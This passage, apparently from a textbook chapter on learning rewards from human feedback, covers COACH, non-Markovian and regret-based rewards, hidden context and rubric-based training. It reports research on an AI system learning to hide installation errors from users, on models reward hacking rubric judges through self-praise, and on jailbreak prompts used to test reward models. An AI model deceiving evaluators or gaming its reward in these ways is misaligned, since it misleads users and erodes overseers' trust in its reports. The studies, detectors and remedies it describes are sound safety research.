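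The dog experiment only partly fits this account. An "alright" dog that repeats its usual detour is doing no better or worse than before, so the advantage of its first step is 0, but participants gave that step −18.3 on average. Perhaps they also had the shortest route in mind, or lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

### How COACH uses this kind of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a learning method, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), for trainers who judge in this relative way. In an ordinary actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH has a human critic. As Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, explain, the update is the standard one with the person's feedback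 in place of the advantage:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the step size and f is the feedback. The term ∇π(s,a) gives the direction in which to change θ to make the chosen action more likely. Dividing by the action's current probability, π(s,a), compensates for the system updating common actions more often because it tries them more often.

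For example, suppose a chatbot chooses between two replies that both start with a score of 0. The probability of choosing the first is σ of its score minus the other's, which is initially 50%. The chatbot sends the first reply and receives feedback of +1. With α = 0.1, the update raises that reply's score by 0.05 and lowers the other's by 0.05, so the probability rises to 52.5%. Feedback of +4 would have raised it to 59.9%, and feedback of −1 would have lowered it to 47.5%. The scores don't change when the trainer gives no feedback, so the trainer can stop praising a reply once the chatbot has learned it.

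If the feedback equals the advantage, these updates on average follow the slope of the expected return. The policy then settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. Like TAMER, the method relies on the trainer to consider the distant future and doesn't add up praise.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of them. One of the researchers was the trainer, so the demonstration is little evidence of how ordinary users would fare. The researchers found a clear reason for some of TAMER's failures. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward, because TAMER had treated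 the single reward as a new and much lower estimate of the value of staying still. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

Arumugam and colleagues later extended COACH to deep neural networks, and people taught the resulting agent simple tasks in Minecraft in 10 to 15 minutes.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original method gives late steps as much weight as early ones, as if the discount rate γ were always 1. This can lead to the wrong policy when γ is lower. Their version multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges whether the trainer reports the advantage, the immediate reward or only whether the action was correct. This is useful because a designer rarely knows which of these a trainer has in mind, but the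 proofs assume that the trainer reports the same one every time and makes no errors.

If chatbot users judge as the dog trainers did, a company should be careful about combining ratings from different versions of its chatbot. The same reply might have earned a 4 when most replies were poor and a 3 a year later, when replies had improved. Nobody in these experiments rated a chatbot, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

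### Memory and mood

The evaluator may also remember what happened earlier in the task. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, and non-Markovian if it also depends on earlier states or actions.

The company that wanted matching spelling in its emails and chats needed a non-Markovian reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives another example, in which a robot should go all the way round a grid in either direction, but the state records only its position. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot has been travelling.

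Such tasks aren't especially rare. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, checking whether any Markovian reward made all the acceptable policies equally good and better than the rest. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. The share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. More sets passed when the acceptable policies could differ in value, as long as each beat the rest. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to a language for expressing preferences over behaviour. In those terms, the grid task is a meaning that Markovian rewards can't express.

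As with the spelling, the remedy is to add the missing piece of history to the state. A reward machine does this systematically, using a small diagram of states and transitions to track the events that affect the reward. Suppose customers dislike repeating an order number they gave in an earlier chat. The reward machine would need two states, "not yet given" and "given". Asking for the number would earn 0 in the first state and −1 in the second. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that the problem becomes Markovian once the system can observe the machine's state as well as its usual input.

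Ordinary reward machines output a fixed number for each transition, so they can't represent a reward that varies at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards, which matters if the rewards are human ratings. A reward machine still relies on a list of relevant events, such as "customer gives order number".

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tried to learn the relevant memory from examples instead. They assume that the evaluator has a hidden state h, which might represent a memory, a bias or a mood. It changes at each step, and the total score for a run is:

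G = ΣR(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The function δ describes how each event changes the hidden state. A neural network with a built-in memory learns δ and R together from only the total score for each run. In one test, a simulated agent earned a reward for entering a treasure zone only if it had already collected a key from another zone. In another, the treasure gave a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step after that. The recorded state included only the agent's position, so the network had to learn that the key or the time affected the reward. Agents trained with the learned rewards and memory performed as well as, and sometimes better than, agents with access to the true ones.

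A program produced all the scores in these tests, so no real person's mood affected them. Early and colleagues also limited the network's memory to two numbers because they knew two were enough for these tasks, but nobody would know the right size with real evaluators.

The formula also leaves out moods with outside causes. The hidden state starts at the same value in every run and changes only in response to recorded states and actions, so two customers who have the same conversation end up with the same h. The model could learn that customers grow irritable after a third request for their order number, but it couldn't represent a customer who arrived irritable because of a bad day at work, so it would still give both parcel customers the same rating.

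### What the evaluator thinks was achievable

A customer who knows that the shop never refunds sale items may be content with a polite refusal. A customer who believes the chatbot could have approved the refund may rate the same refusal a 1. Both compare what happened with what they think could have happened.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, build this comparison into the way a program interprets people's choices. The usual method assumes that people who compare two short clips prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues instead assume that people prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is:

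regret = V\*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V\*(end)]

V\*(start) is the best return achievable from the clip's first state, and V\*(end) is the best return achievable from its last.

They illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts in a safe position and drives towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −10 for a scrape and −100 for a crash, and a safe position has a value of 0. The total reward is 0 for the first clip and −10 for the second, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first, even though the car is about to crash. The first clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. If a scrape was the best possible outcome in the second clip, its regret is −10 − (−10 + 0) = 0, so the regret model predicts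 that people will prefer the second.

To test which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step had a small cost. Excluding people who seemed not to understand the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The average prediction penalty was 0.62 for the usual model, 0.57 for the regret model and 0.69 for a coin toss, which means they typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 54%, 57% and 50%. The regret model predicted better but left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

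The improvement mattered most when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues split the comparisons into groups and trained a system on each. With about 18 to 90 comparisons per group, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

Regret can also reveal things about the reward that total reward can't. Suppose the van gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches its destination. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it +1, and the van's best plan is now to drive around forever. The usual model's predictions for clips of equal length don't change, because they depend only on differences in total reward. The regret model's predictions do change, because the best plan has changed. Knox and colleagues prove that a program can always recover a reward with the right optimal policies from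 unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model, and that the usual model doesn't guarantee this.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful when a customer doesn't know what a company's systems can do. To calculate regret, the program also needs the best achievable return under a reward that it hasn't finished learning. On the grid, Knox and colleagues approximated this using a set of policies prepared in advance, which would be much harder to do for open-ended conversation.

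*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a related problem, in which people judge by regret but the program is designed as if they judged by total reward. The program then learns the optimal advantage, which compares each action with the best one available, and uses it as if it were the reward. This score is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest, so a system that takes the highest-scoring action at each step, without adding up future scores, will still behave well.

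Regret compares an action with the best possible behaviour, whereas COACH's advantage compares it with the learner's usual behaviour. In the dog experiment, regret would predict the same criticism of the detour in all three groups. That fits the feedback given to the "alright" and "good" dogs reasonably well but can't explain the praise for the "bad" dog. COACH's advantage explains that praise but not the criticism of the "alright" dog. A model of these trainers would probably need both comparisons.

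### What the evaluator can see

Evaluators can only judge what they know about. A user may approve of an answer without seeing the web pages the chatbot read or the commands it ran. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what RLHF learns when the system sees everything and the evaluator sees only part of it.

In one model of human feedback, the evaluator sees an observation o and forms a belief B(s|o), which gives a probability to each sequence of events s that might have produced o. The evaluator then judges the expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF treats this judgement as if it were based on what really happened, so it rewards the system for behaviour that looks good to the evaluator.

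In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a system installs software for a user who reads only a log. A successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −6 and no attempt 0. The system can hide error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. Suppose a user who sees no trace of an attempt is 90% sure that the system didn't try. The apparent value of a hidden failure is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. If half of all attempts succeed, the average apparent value is 0 when errors are shown and (6 − 0.6)/2 = 2.7 when they are hidden. Training will favour hiding errors, although the installation fails just as often.

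Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy scores higher in training because it makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more than the best policy would. A suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem, which they call overjustification. If users doubt that a silent installation worked, the system may learn to print long, unwanted reports to prove that it did. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

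They prove that RLHF must cause at least one of these problems under three conditions: each state always produces the same observation, RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't score highest in training. Compared with the optimal policy, the RLHF policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. More comparisons from the same evaluators won't help, since the result already assumes an unlimited number.

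The obvious remedy is to include the evaluator's view in the model. If the program is given what the evaluator saw and believed, it can look for a reward that, together with this information, explains the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed, and the method found the best policy in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck because, under their theory, the choices didn't contain enough information to determine the reward.

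This shortage of information arises when different events look identical to the evaluator. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the system was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and values what they see at 3, the outcomes might be worth 3 and 3, 0 and 6, or −94 and 100, since each pair averages 3. The evaluator's comparisons would be the same for all three pairs. The last pair would give the system a strong incentive to hide errors if hiding them were worth 100.

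The researchers also knew the simulated evaluators' beliefs exactly. Real users' beliefs differ, and a company would have to estimate them. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimate cause only small errors in the learned reward, but only for cases in which the evaluator's choices contain enough information. They suggest letting evaluators question the system about relevant facts, or paying for full inspection of some cases. Both options give evaluators better information, which leaves less for the program to infer.

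### Who is judging

Companies that combine feedback from thousands of people often discard the names, so the evaluator's identity becomes hidden context. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns from comparisons when people disagree and the data doesn't show who made each comparison.

Suppose 60% of users value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone chooses the reply they value more, so A wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A. Training a system on this reward will favour A, even though A's average value is only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

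The result would be the same if the minority valued B at 1,000 or at only 1, though in the latter case A actually would have the higher average, 0.6 to 0.4. Because these situations produce identical comparisons, no method can distinguish them from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this claim.

They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly improves most conversations but badly harms the students who need the money.

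With more than two replies, the fitted reward doesn't always follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks replies by Borda count, an old voting rule, which here means the average probability that a reply is preferred to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared. Suppose 60% of users rank three replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. The fitted reward therefore puts B first, although most users prefer A to B and adding C didn't change anyone's preference between them.

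Users who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5. A would then come first with 0.6, as those users wanted.

Hidden context does little harm when people's departures from the average value are random, independent and equally spread for every reply, because comparisons then usually rank the replies in the same order as their average values. Occasional misreadings might meet these conditions. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet them, because opinions about the grants differ much more than opinions about most other advice.

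Numerical ratings would avoid the Borda problem in principle, because a model fitted to them learns the average value, so strong feelings count for more. But people use rating scales differently, and a five-point scale can't record that B is ten times as important to one person as A is to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide the outcome.

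They propose that the reward model predict a range of values for each reply, with a wide range showing that people disagree. They tested this on a set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, in which some evaluators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The combined data don't show which instruction an evaluator was following. One version of the method attributed 89% of the variation in value to the replies themselves when it learned from the helpfulness data, and 77% when it learned from the harmlessness data. The figure fell to 53% on the combined data, so the method could detect that information was missing without being told what it was.

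This information can help keep a reward model from scoring harmful answers above safe ones. The researchers collected "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired each with one harmful and one safe answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a range of values and judged each answer by the low end of that range did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

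In the late parcel example, such a model could estimate that the reply is worth about 3.5 on average and that customers disagree sharply about it, but it couldn't identify which sort of customer is asking now.

### Can a large enough state solve the problem?

If a judgement depends on z, we can include z in the state, and the reward is still a function of state and action, R(s,a). But we can do this with any data, because whenever two judgements differ, we can add another variable to explain the difference. An added input helps only if it is available to the system before it chooses a reply. The rating that the customer is about to give, for example, would make the function perfectly accurate, but it isn't available in time.

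Many of the inputs are hard to know. A company can record which version of its chatbot a customer used and whether they have complained before, but it has to infer their mood and beliefs from their behaviour. A rating of 2 might come from a calm customer who disliked the reply or an angry one who thought it was fine. As Lang and colleagues point out, a program can't learn both what people value and how they turn those values into choices without making further assumptions.

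Extra inputs also require more data. Ten yes-or-no facts about a customer have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If a company has 10,000 ratings of the same reply, it has fewer than ten per combination on average. With a random error of one point per rating, the typical error of the average grows from 0.01 for the whole group to about 0.3 for each combination. Histories require even more data, because if ten different things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives this as a reason to doubt that rewards based on whole histories are reasonable to learn.

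A model has fewer numbers to estimate if each of the ten facts adds or subtracts a fixed amount in it. It then needs only eleven, one for each fact and a baseline. But it will be wrong wherever facts interact, for instance if a late delivery annoys only customers who have a deadline.

The company must also decide how to use each input. The customer's deadline should affect which reply the chatbot chooses, because a customer with a deadline may be better off with a refund. If cheerful customers rate every reply a point higher, the model should correct for their mood when it learns from their ratings, because the mood doesn't make the replies better. Both inputs improve the prediction of ratings, so the company can't tell from accuracy alone which differences it should respond to and which it should correct for.

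## The view that judgement should be broken into written criteria

A company can decide for itself what a good reply should do and write this down as criteria. One criterion might be that the reply says when the parcel will arrive. A language model can usually tell whether a reply meets that criterion, and a manager can read the criterion and object to it. On this view, no program can compute the judgement as a whole, but much of it can be divided into questions that a model can answer reliably and people can inspect.

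Researchers call the list of questions a rubric, a term from school marking. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) expect a rubric to state its criteria in words, organise them explicitly, keep them independent of one another, and phrase each so that separate checks give the same result. Some rubrics grade several qualities on a scale, such as clarity from 1 to 5. Others contain only yes-or-no questions, and most of the training methods in this section use that kind.

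Written criteria are useful for training mainly because they allow partial credit. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues contrast partial credit with a reward that records only success or failure and with a single overall score. A system that meets four criteria out of five can be rewarded for coming close, and a developer can see which one it missed.

### How the marks become a reward

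Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, train a language model as follows:

1. A strong language model reads a question with a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. An LLM judge marks each answer on each criterion.
4. A program combines the marks into a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

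One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. One criterion requires the answer to use the standard formula, which gives 780 units, and another requires it to advise giving only about 150 in the first four hours. These criteria apply only to this question. When the researchers used one generic list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", the trained model did worse.

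In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary language model with fixed instructions as the judge. They give it the conversation, the answer and the numbered criteria. For each criterion, it returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. They instruct it to consider every part of a multi-part criterion.

If s_j is the mark for criterion j, either 0 or 1, and w_j is the criterion's weight, the reward is:

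R = Σw_j s_j / Σw_j

Suppose the company's rubric for a late parcel has three criteria. The reply should say when the parcel will arrive (weight 5), offer a refund (weight 3) and apologise (weight 2). A reply that gives only the arrival date scores 5/10 = 0.5. A reply that apologises and offers a refund but gives no date scores (3 + 2)/10, which is also 0.5.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This version performed best overall, which suggests that a fixed sum misses something the judge can take into account. But nobody can trace the single score back to particular criteria, which removes part of the appeal of rubrics.

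### When different answers earn the same score

Equal scores matter because the usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same question with one another. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

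This happens often with a pass-or-fail reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight answers. The chance that they all fail or all succeed is 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or about 43%. Partial credit makes such groups rarer, but two answers with different merits can still tie, as the two parcel replies do.

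Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a remedy from the design of exams. Instead of adding up points, they treat the marks as evidence about a single hidden quality z and ask which value of z best explains them. The probability that an answer of quality z meets criterion j is:

P_j(z) = Φ(a_j(z − b_j))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The difficulty b_j is therefore the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a_j sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. The reward is the z that maximises:

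Σ ln(probability of each mark, given z) − z²/2σ²

The last term pulls the estimate towards 0, the quality of an average answer, and a larger σ weakens the pull. A small neural network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its wording, then adjusts its predictions as new marks arrive.

In the parcel example, suppose that giving the date is easy (b = −1), apologising is of medium difficulty (b = 0) and offering a refund is hard (b = 1). With every a_j and σ equal to 1, the reply that gives only the date gets a reward of −0.34 and the other gets 0.25. This breaks the tie, but the calculation doesn't use the company's weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the date criterion has a discrimination of 2, meaning that good replies almost never fail it, the rewards become −0.36 and −0.41 and the order reverses. The method measures how informative a mark is about quality, but a company may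 have reasons to care about a criterion that is not very informative.

Yazdani and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions, scoring answers by the share of criteria they met. The small model Qwen3.5-4B averaged 73.4% when trained on ordinary points and 1.7 percentage points more with the new reward. On two other models the difference was close to zero (−0.2 and +0.1), and each condition had only one training run, so the gain may not be general. The time the method saves may be more useful. It can pick the most informative criteria and skip the rest. With half the criteria, it stayed within 0.1 percentage points of ordinary training with all of them and cut judging time roughly in half.

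The method also assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. This assumption fails if a rubric asks for both brevity and thoroughness, because improving one may worsen the other.

### What training on rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. For comparison, they trained the same model on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. The best rubric method did up to 31% better in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is more persuasive because GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, whereas HealthBench itself grades with rubrics and so may favour a model trained on them.

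A further experiment shows where the improvement comes from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which physicians had written criteria, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
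| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Machine-written criteria, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Seeing a reference answer helped the judge almost as much as machine-written criteria did without one. Criteria written by physicians were no better than those a model wrote from a good answer. Knowing what a good answer contains therefore seems to matter more than who writes the criteria, though somebody still has to supply that knowledge. Weighting the criteria by importance mattered little. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

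Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, used experts more sparingly. The task was to rewrite a user's question as a better search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: a rewrite should keep the user's intent, keep names and numbers, be specific, and be well formed. Before training, they checked that a judge using these criteria ranked rewrites as the experts did.

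They then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a mixture of the rubric score and an automatic score for the search results. The model found an answer in the top three results up to 6% more often than when it was trained on pass-or-fail rewards. The mixed reward gave different scores to answers in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for the pass-or-fail reward. However, the automatic score relied on known correct answers, so the study doesn't show how much the experts' criteria contributed. Search is also an easier case than customer satisfaction, which has no known correct answers to check against.

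Rubrics can also reward the steps behind an answer. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to write criteria for 50,248 questions about images. The criteria covered what the image shows, whether the reasoning follows and whether the answer obeys the instructions. Each criterion stated the relevant visual fact, so the judge scored answers without seeing the images. The trained model outperformed one trained only on whether its final answers were correct.

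### Agreement with human ratings

Judges are fairly consistent, though they can still disagree with people. When Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on each criterion and answer, an average of 1.27% of verdicts differed from the consensus.

*CogEvol* (2026) presents a family of models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching. It reports that its judge was initially too generous, giving 91% of one model's pages full marks for scientific correctness, which left training with little to distinguish good pages from mediocre ones. Rewriting the judge's instructions to describe what each grade looks like reduced the share with full marks to 3%.

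Stricter marking is useful only if it also ranks pages more accurately. The developers compared the judge's scores with human ratings of 128 pages using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The new instructions raised the correlation from 0.672 to 0.741, and adding automatic checks of whether the pages worked raised it to 0.749. These figures may be too high because the developers had used the same measure to choose between versions of the instructions, and the pages came from only eight prompts.

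Agreement between human and AI marks depends heavily on the criterion. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) compared the two for 58 conversations with chatbots set up by teachers. It used weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 for whether the chatbot was responsive but 0.60 for whether it stayed in character. A judge in *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) agreed with a human rater on 38 of 40 answers, but the rater was one of the researchers who had built the test.

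Training with GRPO also depends on rubric scores agreeing with human judgement about the order of answers to the same task. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with a human ranking in financial research. On legal work, its scores separated broad levels of quality but were weak at ordering answers within a task. A high correlation across many tasks or models can hide this weakness. CogEvol's figures could have the same problem, because the 128 pages mixed the work of a small model and a much larger one.

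### Learning to satisfy the list

The main objection to rubric rewards is that a system may learn to meet the criteria without doing the task well. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a proxy score while what it is meant to measure gets worse. It is hard to study in ordinary training because nobody knows the true quality of each answer or exactly what the judge's biases are.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a known bias. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and another looked only for a particular feature, such as the answer praising itself. The reward was the rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the feature was present. The researchers could therefore watch the two parts separately. They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on two tasks, and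 hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. The table gives the training step at which it began:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | None | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | None |

After these points, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1, below its starting score, after learning to praise itself. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model that had learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without a bias. The researchers suspect that this evaluator also rewarded its habits.

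Hacking tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature appeared in good answers early in training. Self-praise mostly appeared in poor answers at first, so the model took longer to learn to exploit it. Real biases may be weaker than a planted bonus of 0.5, so the experiment is better evidence of how hacking develops than of how often it happens.

Mahmoud and colleagues found reward hacking without planting any flaws. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the judges' marks. Of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly marked as satisfied, all three models rejected 39% at the start of training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

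Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer merely implied, and mistook a related topic for the specific point required.

A judge may even credit an answer for content it doesn't contain. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion and deleted the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. If generic reassurance earns the same mark as the required information, training gives the model no incentive to provide the information.

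### Proposed remedies

Answers lose less overall quality when a stronger judge is used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues asked language models to rate whole answers on a seven-point scale, without a rubric. Training with the weak judge had lowered the ratings of medical answers by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 for the stronger judge. For science answers, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The stronger judge costs considerably more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak ones.

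Fan and Yoon instead make the judge check for evidence. The judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the mark, so a generous overall impression can't earn an answer credit for missing content. They also revise vague criteria during training and test whether a separate model can answer factual questions from the response alone. Together, these changes raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over training with an ordinary fixed judge. Because PubMedQA has correct answers, the gain can't come merely from learning to score well with a rubric judge.

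When software can test a quality directly, developers can use it instead of a judge to score that quality. CogEvol's original reward for web pages relied on screenshots, and training produced educational games that looked attractive but didn't work. More training on games made the problem worse. The developers added a program that operated each page's controls, scored unresponsive pages zero, and retrained from the same starting point with the same data. Training had lowered the game score by 12.1 points with the old reward, but raised it by 5.8 with the new one. The larger model's game score under the new measure was 18.8 with the old reward and 57.6 with the new one. Human testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable before the fix and 3 of 30 afterwards, though the prompts differed between the two rounds.

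Changing the rubric may also make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template can't reliably earn all the points. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training.

If developers can't prevent reward hacking, they can try to detect it and stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues compare how likely the model is to give a rubric-guided answer when it is shown the rubric and when it isn't. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' scores. When the training judge was weak, its own scores gave no useful warning. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches training logs for suspicious habits. It detected all six cases of hacking and placed five of them within 16 steps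 of the reference point. They tested it only on runs with a single planted bias, so a mixture of subtle habits could be harder to find.

### What no list captures

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by asking the same three leading models to compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions when given the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

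The trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on the seven-point scale, but lost 2.91 for concision, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The rubrics help to explain why, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. The researchers say it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

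Both verdicts came from language models, so they don't establish which answers patients or doctors would prefer. The researchers acknowledge that the link to the rubrics' weights is only a correlation, and they didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would remove the problem. Adding "is concise" to every rubric might not be enough, because the right length depends on the reader and on what else the answer says. A warning may improve a short answer but be one too many in a long one, and a weighted sum gives it the same credit in both.

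Whether an answer satisfies a customer can depend on facts outside the answer. The late-parcel rubric can't include a birthday that nobody mentioned, though it could reward the chatbot for asking about deadlines. Fan and Yoon describe a medical rubric that similarly required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit for asking. Asking about deadlines would also annoy some customers who had no deadline and only wanted to know the delivery day, and whoever wrote the rubric would have to decide how much that should count.

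## The view that there is no fixed function to learn

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions the assumption that raters' answers are noisy samples of one stable target. A company relies on that assumption if it expects a reward model to learn customers' existing judgements, so that it doesn't have to decide how much each quality of a reply should count, as it would when writing a rubric.

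A fourth view is that there may be no fixed function to learn. People often form a judgement only when asked for it, and the wording of the question affects what they decide. The system they are judging can also change what they like. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* accepts part of this view when it warns that some tasks may have no single correct preference.

The psychologist Paul Slovic illustrates the disagreement with an old story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that the evidence favours the third umpire. The usual reward model corresponds to the first, whose calls are a true value plus some error.

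This view is about whether customers would have given the same ratings if the company had asked differently or built a different chatbot. It is consistent with some function fitting the ratings the company did collect.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested casino patrons in Las Vegas. Each patron chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. A typical pair, in chips worth 25 cents, was:

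- Safer bet: an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
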